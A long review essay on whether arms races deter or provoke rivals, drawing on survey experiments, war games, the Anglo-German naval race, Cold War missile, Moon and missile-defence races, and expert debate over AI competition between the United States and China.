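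In *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo asked Americans to judge the resolve of states that differed in many respects at once. Participants relied heavily on capabilities, along with the stakes, the signals and the states' past actions. If foreign leaders also treat strength as evidence of will, a technological lead could make a state look more resolved, which would favour racing. Participants also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers, so a democracy in a race may find it harder to convince others that it would fight.

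### Chinese and American respondents

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran the experiment closest to the current rivalry, in both China and the United States, and described it in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They found signs of the security dilemma among ordinary people in both countries, especially in China. They also tested a common remedy, asking participants to consider the other side's point of view, which changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. Someone who imagines how threatening their own country looks may conclude that the other side is about to respond, and want to arm first.

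Leaders rarely judge a rival by themselves. In a large experiment on group decisions, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. First impressions may therefore matter more than any later signal. If so, a race that begins after twenty years of rivalry will have little effect on how a group of advisers judges the other side's resolve.

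Intuition may also help to explain why governments find the case for racing persuasive. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, instinctive judgement favours standing firm, while careful thought leans towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people decided under time pressure and a large study of the words of American officials during the Cold War. This evidence concerns how people choose to act, and does little to show whether firmness works.

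### From survey answers to government decisions

Experimenters assign the signals at random, so they can attribute differences in participants' answers to the signals, which historians and statisticians can seldom do. They learn how people interpret a signal but not how a government would respond to it, because participants have no army or budget, face no voters, and lose nothing by guessing wrong.

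Using ordinary citizens as subjects is a smaller problem than it looks. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The artificial scenarios may be a larger problem. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated several well-known survey experiments with varying amounts of detail. Invented situations gave much the same results as real ones, but extra context weakened the effects. Quek deliberately kept his scenario sparse to isolate each kind of cost, so a real signal, received amid other news about a rival, would probably have less effect.

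### When the signal is AI

Very few experiments use a rival's progress in technology as the signal. The most relevant is a set of crisis games that the CSIS Futures Lab held in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security and faced a crisis with a rival great power. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its national security institutions. The variation had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

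The games therefore give no sign that a rival's AI made experienced players more cautious or more alarmed. But war games usually have few players, so a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The players were also already in a crisis, when available military forces may matter more than the rival's software. AI systems in early 2023 could also do far less than those of late 2026, so the same information might worry players more now.

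In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. Their participants were members of the British Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. Some participants were told that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others that it would not. In all three groups, there was at least some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or made people more willing to back down, but the results varied between groups.

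In this experiment AI works by tying hands, because a computer that has been switched on will follow its program even where a human leader may shrink from nuclear war. The effect comes from giving up control, so a state that leads in AI but keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons would not gain it. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control. Schwartz and Horowitz warn strongly against abandoning that commitment, partly because of cases like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American attack to be a false alarm.

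Only one experiment, a tiny pilot, uses a sudden Chinese lead in AI as the signal. The post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test on 42 readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. About half of them imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's military. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38 per cent of this group, about eight people, authorised one.

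That is consistent with the fear that a lead can provoke an attack. But the scenario strongly steered participants towards a strike, and there was no version in which China was merely level. The same participants also thought future cooperation more likely than the control group did, putting the chance of an agreed pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with the control group's 13 per cent. Imagining a crisis may make people think that governments will want to avoid one.

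Other recent work with AI addresses different questions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes American officers trust AI in their own decisions, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI systems as the players in a war game. In a survey published in 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, tested messages about an American-Chinese arms race on the American public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded that warnings about the danger have to explain the policy trade-offs. The survey's messages were arguments about racing, whereas a signal would be news of what the rival had done.

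### A more informative experiment

A better test would give Chinese and American participants a report on the other country's AI programme. The report would describe the rival as level or clearly ahead, and its programme as profitable or as a heavy sacrifice, with each description chosen at random. Participants would estimate how likely the rival was to fight over a named territory, how likely their own side was to succeed there, and how much their country would lose by waiting. These estimates correspond to p, q and L in the deterrence formula. Participants would then choose whether their government should hold back, spend more or act at once.

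The researchers would also have to ask what participants believed beforehand, because news of a Chinese lead would not be new to participants who already thought China was ahead. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, according to Seth and Quaggin in the *South China Morning Post*.

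Researchers can recruit participants in China. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang ran a survey experiment there on how news of American political divisions affects opinions about Chinese foreign policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of attitudes to AI risk reached students at two elite Chinese universities through online forums open only to current students. Officials would be harder to recruit, and many might not answer frankly.

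The experiment would need to be larger than Quek's, which had about 140 people in each group. Judging by the spread of his results, researchers would need about 530 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as that of instalment costs. With four versions of the report, that means over 2,000 people in each country. If racing deters, participants who read about a clear lead should give their own side a lower chance of success and more often choose to hold back. If it frightens them, they should expect to lose more by waiting and more often choose to spend or strike.

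## The naval race before 1914 and three Cold War races

Governments, unlike participants in experiments, judge each other's signals with a great deal at stake. For older races, historians can often read what officials wrote privately about the other side. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in long-range missiles, in sending people to the Moon and in missile defence research. Too much else was happening in each case for historians to isolate the race's effect, but they can trace what each side saw, concluded and did next.

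### A fleet built to deter Britain

In June 1897 Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral about to take over Germany's Imperial Navy Office, wrote that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea and the one against which it most needed a fleet as a political instrument. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to building that fleet. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, describes the fleet as a deterrent that was also meant to make Britain accept Germany as an equal imperial power.

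Tirpitz argued, in what became known as the risk theory, that Germany needed a fleet only about two-thirds as large as the Royal Navy, concentrated in the North Sea. Britain might defeat this fleet but lose so many ships that France or Russia could then threaten it. In the deterrence formula, the fleet would work mainly by raising C, the cost to Britain of a war it expected to win.

According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016), Tirpitz calculated that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of victory, and he thought Britain could neither afford nor crew so many. Seligmann explains the assumptions behind this calculation in a chapter of *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). Tirpitz expected much of the British fleet to stay overseas guarding the empire. German battleships could be cheaper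 because they had to fight only in the North Sea, while British ones needed longer range and better crew quarters. A fleet intended mainly for political pressure did not have to be ready for battle all year. Battleship design had changed little since 1894, and he assumed it would keep changing slowly. All this depended on Britain continuing to act as it did when he made his plans.

Tirpitz's fleet could deter Britain only if Britain knew about it, but Germany would be weak during the many years of building, and Britain might attack before the fleet was finished. The government therefore did not publicly admit that it was building against Britain. As late as January 1907, Eduard Capelle, one of Tirpitz's advisers, warned against building faster because Germany would be blamed for starting an arms race.

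### Britain's answer

Historians disagree about how soon the Admiralty took the German fleet seriously. Revisionists argue that the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers attacking British trade, and that it used public alarm about Germany to get larger budgets. Seligmann replies that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that Russia could hardly have been a major threat after Japan destroyed most of its navy in 1904–05. Bönker thinks the British noticed the German programme quickly, but that other rivals shaped their shipbuilding until well after 1906. If he is right, Tirpitz's deterrent had little influence on British construction for most of its first decade.

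Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, competed on ship design as well as numbers. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, was faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship, and the navy made each later class larger still. Fisher called this "plunging". An earlier director of naval construction had thought it foolish for the country with the most ships to make existing ships obsolete. Fisher reasoned that British yards built faster than anyone else's, so Britain could bring out a better design just when a rival's newest ships were too far along in construction to change.

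The policy was expensive for both countries, but much more so for Germany. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks for a class launched in 1902–03 to 45 million for the last class finished before the war. Between 1905 and 1914 the German naval budget rose by 105 per cent, from 233 million marks to 479 million. Britain's rose by 32 per cent between 1904–05 and 1913–14, to £48.7 million. Innovation helped Britain, the richer side, stay ahead because it raced in both quality and numbers. This runs against Huntington's expectation that innovation evens out two rivals' strength.

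Fisher also wanted to deter Germany. He and King Edward VII stressed the strength of the Royal Navy and the weakness of Germany's position, hoping to persuade leaders in Berlin that war was not in their interest. Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly in 1905 that the navy would strike before the other side could read in the newspapers that war had begun. His speech caused alarm in Germany, where many people already feared that the British would attack the new fleet in harbour and destroy it, as they had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen during the Napoleonic Wars. German officers understood, as Fisher intended, that the Royal Navy was stronger and readier than theirs. They also feared that it might attack without warning, which gave them another reason to build.

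Alarm in Britain reached its height in 1909. Germany's navy law of 1908 had raised its building rate to four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) a year, and the British suspected that German yards were secretly working faster still. In March 1909 the minister for the navy, Reginald McKenna, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 ships of the new dreadnought types by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine by then. Britain ordered eight such ships in a single year, and the Liberal government raised taxes to help pay for them, which led to a constitutional crisis.

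Attempts to negotiate a limit failed. When Tirpitz asked through a private channel in 1908 whether Britain would restrict the size of ships and guns, Fisher replied that he would see Tirpitz damned first. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, visited Berlin in February 1912. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not give, and Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked. Germany passed a new navy law that spring.

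Germany's 1912 law added few battleships but provided for 15,000 more officers and men, so that the country could keep about four-fifths of its fleet ready for war all year. Winston Churchill, by then Britain's navy minister, dropped the savings he had been planning and found ways to keep more ships at home. British intelligence then learned from the German press that the German fleet could not find enough engineers and petty officers. Churchill concluded that Germany would have three fewer ships in full commission than he had expected and cut back his own increase to match, a rare case in which better information about a rival led a government to do less.

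By August 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required. Britain had ordered 32 battleships, not counting battlecruisers, and stationed those in service in the North Sea, facing Germany.

Britain also settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The risk theory had assumed that France or Russia would be waiting to exploit British losses, and the agreements removed that threat. By 1912 Britain was moving battleships home from the Mediterranean while France concentrated its own there. The German fleet was only one reason for the agreements. Britain and France wanted to settle disputes over Egypt and Morocco, Russia needed calm after its defeat by Japan, and German diplomacy over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 drew the other powers closer together. But the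 agreements made it easier for Britain to concentrate against Germany, and Britain entered the war in August 1914 even though the German fleet was meant to deter it from doing so.

### Did the naval race help cause the war?

Seligmann argues in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues that losing the race made the German navy more dangerous. Tirpitz needed about twenty years of peace to finish his programme, so while he believed in it he opposed any foreign adventure that might bring war. After 1912 the government prioritised the army, and he could not get the money to build faster. In October 1913 he said that it would be more honourable for a great nation to fight for its highest goal, and perhaps go down, than to give up its future.

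The German navy's timetable also favoured war in 1914. Its dreadnoughts could not pass easily between the Baltic and the North Sea until engineers widened the Kiel Canal that summer. The British admiral Sir John Jellicoe had pointed out in September 1913 that his fleet would be at its weakest relative to Germany's at the turn of 1914–15. After that, new British ships would increase the Royal Navy's lead again. In the extended formula, L, the loss that Tirpitz expected from waiting, was growing.

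The strongest objection is that the naval race was slowing down. Germany had cut its building from four capital ships a year to two, and the two governments were quietly coming to accept a ratio of about three British ships to two German. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds that the race between the continental armies affected the outbreak and timing of the war more directly. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and most of the increase went to armies.

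Germany passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913, France lengthened military service in 1913, and Russia passed its own law in 1914. Stevenson describes a race for trained soldiers in which new weapons played a small part. This fits Huntington's view that races in numbers are more dangerous than races in new weapons. But Stevenson also describes an arms build-up in the late 1880s that ended in a fairly stable balance, so the kind of race does not determine the outcome by itself.

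Bönker holds that the naval race created distrust, left less room for diplomacy and affected how British leaders saw the invasions of Belgium and France, but he does not think it caused the decision for war. In his view, defeat in the race also fed a panic among German elites about losing their place as a world power, and this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. This claim goes further than the evidence of the navy's timetable, since the chancellor and the army had more influence on the decision than Tirpitz did, and the generals were mainly worried about Russia's recovery.

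British superiority at sea did not deter Germany either. Britain had convinced German leaders by then that they could not match the Royal Navy, but this had little bearing on the war they were planning. They hoped to defeat France within weeks, and a blockade would take much longer to hurt them.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union began the Cold War far behind in nuclear weapons, and its leaders responded by acting tougher. Sergey Radchenko, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, reports that Stalin ordered his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to make no concessions at talks in London a month after Hiroshima, because even a small compromise might have looked like giving in to the American bomb. Western governments took this stubbornness for expansionism. In 1946 Molotov implied that the Soviet Union already had the bomb, three years before it tested one.

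Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s, liked missiles because they were cheap. Officials had estimated in 1953 that a nuclear missile would cost about one million roubles, against 50 or 60 million for a bomber. He also believed that missiles worked as threats. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 over the Suez Canal, Moscow sent them threatening letters, and Khrushchev told Mao Zedong two years later that both countries had stopped at once. Most historians give more weight to American financial pressure on Britain. The letters probably had little effect, but Khrushchev's belief that they had worked gave him confidence in such threats.

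On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The launch was hard evidence that it could build a missile able to reach the United States, but Americans could not tell from it how many such missiles existed. Khrushchev implied that there were many by saying that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

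American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Radchenko puts actual deployment in 1960 at two. The early missile was also unreliable. Two of the sixteen fired between August 1958 and November 1959 overshot by more than 2,000 km, and Khrushchev told Vice President Richard Nixon that his officials had feared one would land in Alaska.

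The United States inferred far more capability from the Soviet effort than there was, but it did not become more restrained. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead, and as president he expanded the American missile force, which reached more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to increase the real American lead. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes that gave no sign of a large Soviet deployment, but he kept them secret to protect the flights. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut his army by 1.2 million men, partly because he trusted in missiles that he had barely begun to deploy.

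### Gilpatric's speech and the road to Cuba

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, later told the Boston public television station WGBH that the new administration had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, which was ahead in numbers, explosive power, reliability and accuracy. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters this, he embarrassed a White House that had won an election on the opposite claim. According to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, further estimates that reached Kennedy that year confirmed that the supposed Soviet lead was a myth.

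On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric announced the American advantage in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use by striking first. The two sides were then in a dispute over Berlin. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric confirmed that the speech was related both to Berlin and to discussions with NATO allies, so reassuring the allies was part of its purpose.

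Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew too, and would say so in public. The timing makes it hard to show that this made him more careful. He had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city six days after it.

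In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some historians think Gilpatric's speech helped push him to do so. His bluff no longer worked and he could not build enough ICBMs quickly, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. He planned to put 40 launchers there when he had at most a few dozen ICBMs at home. On this view, the Americans showed Khrushchev how much they knew, which made his weakness more urgent and so raised L. Jensen's prediction about revealing strength to a worried leader allows for this effect.

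Khrushchev had other motives. He wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he resented American missiles in Turkey. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine treats his low opinion of Kennedy as fundamental. The failed invasion and their meeting in Vienna in June 1961 had convinced him that the president was weak and could be pushed around. Radchenko also reports that Khrushchev thought Kennedy inexperienced and unable to control more warlike men around him.

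This explanation is compatible with the one about the missile balance. Gilpatric's speech concerned capability, and Khrushchev had judged Kennedy's resolve from other events. American superiority could make Khrushchev want to change the balance without persuading him that Kennedy would stop him. The speech came only about seven months before he decided to put missiles in Cuba, which suggests a link, but he had known about the imbalance long before either. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* also treats the earlier myth of a missile gap as a cause, because it increased tension and contributed to the American decision to place missiles in Europe.

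Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba in October 1962 in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. American nuclear superiority may have influenced him, as may stronger American conventional forces around Cuba or the fear of a war that neither leader could control. The Soviet Union then built the ICBM force that Khrushchev had falsely claimed to have, going from 226 missiles in 1965 to 1,434 in 1970.

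### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union put the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961, days before the defeat at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He said that achievements in space were affecting people everywhere who were deciding which road to take. The main audience was therefore third countries, many of them newly independent, which might take either superpower as a model.

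NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo, the American lunar programme, had cost $25.4 billion. The agency's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s. Little of what was spent on Apollo came back through sales, so the programme was much closer to a true sunk cost than most civilian technology is. Kennedy's public deadline added an audience cost, but only for failing to reach the Moon, so the Soviet government could learn little from it about whether he would fight over Berlin.

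Soviet leaders could follow Apollo in the newspapers, and in August 1964 they approved their own programme to land a man on the Moon. Its giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. Because the programme was secret, defeat was much less humiliating than it would have been in a public race. After the American landing in July 1969, the government could claim that it had never been racing, and it did not admit the truth until 1989.

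Apollo may have convinced Soviet officials of American industrial strength, but the Soviet Union showed no general restraint. It increased its ICBM force sixfold between 1965 and 1970 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. It might have done more without Apollo, but nobody has shown that it held back because of the Moon race.

The rivalry did not become a military crisis mainly because neither country would lose any security by arriving second. The American Moon rocket, the Saturn V, was far too large and slow to prepare to be a useful weapon, and the United States kept its military space work separate from NASA. The Soviet Union had no civilian space agency, and the same ministries and design bureaus built its missiles and its lunar craft, but its N1 Moon rocket was no more practical as a weapon than the Saturn V. Apart from lost prestige, L was close to zero, so a laggard had no reason to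 attack and could stop, as the Soviet Union eventually did. Sputnik caused much more fear because its rocket could carry a warhead.

Diplomacy also helped keep the Moon race peaceful. At the United Nations in September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, and in 1967 the two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Their governments had already become more cautious after the Cuban crisis, setting up a direct communications link and agreeing to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. They might therefore have kept the race peaceful even if the technology had been more threatening.

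### Reagan's missile defence and the Soviet reply

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to develop defences against ballistic missiles, partly with space weapons that nobody had yet built. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1984, and journalists called it Star Wars. Reagan said that defence was more moral than threatening mass destruction and would protect against an accidental launch. He also offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Those who credit SDI with winning the Cold War say its purpose was instead to make the Soviet Union compete in a field where the United States was ahead, so that Soviet leaders would realise their economy could not keep up.

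Reagan publicly presented his missile shield as reassuring, but Soviet leaders saw it as a threat. They reasoned that a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack could still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts applied the same logic to Soviet defences in 1983. The United States was also deploying more accurate missiles, including some in Europe that could reach targets near Moscow within minutes. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* finds that Soviet officials saw the shield and the missiles as a coordinated attempt to change the balance of power.

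Until recently, historians had little evidence of how Moscow responded to SDI except memoirs, which conflicted. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that writing on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig used papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig (2013) recalls that the journalist David Hoffman first described such Soviet documents in his book *The Dead Hand*, which also questioned SDI's role in ending the Cold War.

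The papers show that the Soviet response began slowly. In 1983 neither the leadership nor the defence industry grasped how large the American programme, SDI, would be. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless used SDI to justify requests for money. In July 1985 the government approved two large groups of projects, one for ground-based missile defence and the other for space weapons, aiming to have the necessary technology by 1995.

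Most of these projects already existed. The space-based laser Skif, for instance, dated from 1976. Industrial managers had put old plans under a new heading, together with nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite programme, to secure funds. Counting them all as responses to SDI would therefore overestimate how much it made the Soviet Union spend. The same problem affects any claim that a technology race drained a rival, including claims about the Soviet air defences that followed American stealth aircraft.

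The costly response soon lost support. In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in Iceland. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked for measures to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed faster-burning rocket engines to leave defenders less time to fire, missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat, more decoys, and weapons against the shield's satellites. In one design, the largest Soviet missile would have separated into eight upper stages early in flight, giving the defence eight targets instead of one.

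These measures were fairly cheap and mostly used proven technology. In the summer of 1987 the government approved a plan to use them if the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences or if arms talks failed. Podvig argues that the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. That December they signed a treaty with the United States eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The prototype Skif spacecraft had failed to reach orbit in May, after officials removed its weapons-related experiments to protect the negotiations. Work on the laser had stopped by September.

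Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and did not dissuade the Soviet Union from investing in missiles. He reasons that if SDI had driven Soviet concessions, Moscow would have offered more on other weapons in exchange for limits on SDI when talks resumed in 1984 and 1985, but its position had barely changed since 1983. Some of the projects intended to defeat SDI continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

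Timothy Hoyt, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, gives the American build-up more credit. He writes that Soviet leaders were alarmed by SDI and knew they lacked the money and technology to copy it. He adds that after failing to turn Western opinion against the new American weapons, they used arms control to manage the ones that worried them most. His argument does not depend on SDI, because it covers the whole build-up, including bombers, submarines and missiles that already existed. Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, also believes SDI played some part in ending the Cold War, though he was its first chief scientist and has an interest in the answer.

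The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Soviet Union could not match SDI, as Hoyt says, but Podvig shows that it did not need to. Podvig's evidence is stronger on the narrower question of why Moscow stopped objecting, because it comes from documents written at the time. It is weaker on whether SDI helped persuade Gorbachev that the Soviet economy needed reform, since papers from the defence industry would contain little about his reasons. Gorbachev had other reasons for reform, including the cost of the armed forces and an economy that was already failing. SDI may have mattered as one more sign of technological weakness without being the reason for the concessions that followed.

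| Race | What governments signalled | What rivals inferred | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval, 1898–1914 | Germany: war would cost Britain too much. Britain: Germany could not win at sea. | Britain saw a hostile challenge. Germany saw superior strength and feared a surprise attack. | Britain outbuilt Germany, 45 capital ships to 26, and moved towards France and Russia. War came in 1914. | Colonial agreements, crises over Morocco and the Balkans, the race between armies |
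| Missiles, 1957–62 | Khrushchev: the Soviet Union had many missiles. Gilpatric: the United States was far ahead. | Americans overestimated Soviet strength. Khrushchev learned that they had seen through his bluff. | The United States built more missiles. Khrushchev put some in Cuba, then withdrew them, and a large Soviet build-up followed. | Defence of Cuba, Khrushchev's view of Kennedy, American missiles in Turkey |
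| The Moon, 1961–69 | The United States had the better technology and system. | Soviet leaders saw a contest for prestige and secretly joined it. | They lost and denied having raced. Their missile force kept growing. | Caution after the Cuban crisis, the lack of military value in reaching the Moon |
| SDI, 1983–87 | Reagan: defence would make nuclear weapons less dangerous. Supporters: the Soviet Union could not keep up. | Soviet officials saw an attempt to weaken their ability to retaliate. | They funded rival projects, then chose cheap countermeasures and dropped their objections. | Gorbachev's reforms, economic failure, the wider American build-up |

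## Expert arguments about AI as a signal

British officials could watch German shipyards, yet in 1909 they predicted almost twice as many German dreadnoughts as there turned out to be. A government watching a rival's progress in AI has nothing as easy to count as ships, and it also has to work out whether that progress reflects the rival's military strength, its determination, or only its investors' hopes.

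### What a rival can see

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five views of the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her paper that outsiders can see and count nuclear missiles, whereas progress in AI lies mostly in data, private code and computing clusters.

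The effort itself is more visible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that no state could hide a very large AI project, because a rival could track its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. But outsiders can learn from a new data centre only how much computing power a company has bought, not how well its models work, let alone how its government would use them.

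Companies publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe assessments of AI as imprecise and frequently wrong, and expect the two sides to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Even accurate scores in mathematics or programming would help a rival judge general ability in AI but reveal little about q, the rival's chance of success if it attacked. Fearon, in his paper for the 2025 volume, imagines an AI that has brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. Its owner would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and teach its forces to use the drones.

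Private companies build most of the advanced models, so a rival also has to judge whether it is watching a company's effort or a state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, an AI company, as an extension of American state power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 volume, raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. A rival could therefore mistake a product launch for a threat or be unimpressed by a real lead.

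Private investment doesn't show much resolve either, because companies invest in AI in the hope of a profit. Military contracts are a better guide to what a government will pay for its own purposes. Patell and Guest mention American awards to four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, which is small compared with what such companies spend themselves. Some people in the industry expect customers to treat models as interchangeable and switch to whichever is cheapest. The companies might then never recover their money, but the loss would be unintended and would fall on their investors rather than the government.

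A lead may also be short-lived. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe what happened after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Rivals can also train their models on answers from a leader's models. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its systems.

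Under Green and Long's rule for revealing capabilities, this is a serious drawback to displaying them, since a company can give away its most valuable secret by showing that a method works. Some leads last much longer, and Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Both depend on factories and skills that people learn mainly by practice. A lead in making chips is therefore better evidence of lasting capability than a lead in the models that run on them.

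### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples are in the second column of the table.

| Kind of cost | Examples from CSET | Why a rival might discount them |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | The government may be able to drop the promise without much punishment |
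| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | Testing also helps developers, so the net cost may be small |
| Instalment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres | A later government may stop paying |
| Reducible costs | Models whose workings people can inspect, work on standards, alternative designs | The savings may come whether or not the state keeps its word |

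A government or company can use any of these examples to show that it is careful or means to keep to certain limits, and none of them is a larger or faster model. They could reassure a rival without making it any more afraid to attack. CSET treated signalling mainly as a way to avoid misperception, and compared the need for it with the need for a direct line to Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

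CSET examined three cases: military AI and autonomy, American promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and the release of language models by private companies. Promoting democratic AI can be more costly than Washington intends. It may strain relations with partners who do not share democratic values, and it invites charges of hypocrisy when American conduct falls short. Companies complicate signalling further because they may not think about costs as governments do, and their messages can contradict their government's.

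Companies' public promises have tied their hands only loosely. Miles Brundage notes in the 2025 volume that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Reiter found that governments prefer commitments that leave them a way out, and these companies seem to as well.

### Is it an arms race?

American politicians of both parties describe the competition as a race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made global dominance its goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has argued that the United States must accept imperfect control over AI because moving too slowly would be worse. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will fall behind everywhere.

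Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a race because a race needs a finish line. The Moon landing ended the space race, but armies will keep finding new uses for AI as long as they compete. One side could win permanently only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do research, or frightening it into lasting submission, and they think anyone who has such a victory in mind should say so. They also fear that talk of a race helps create one by setting off a security dilemma.

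In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects the "arms race" label but still discusses the risks that military competition can bring. Fearon cites the article for that discussion.

Others expect the race to have a decisive winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. His argument depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it.

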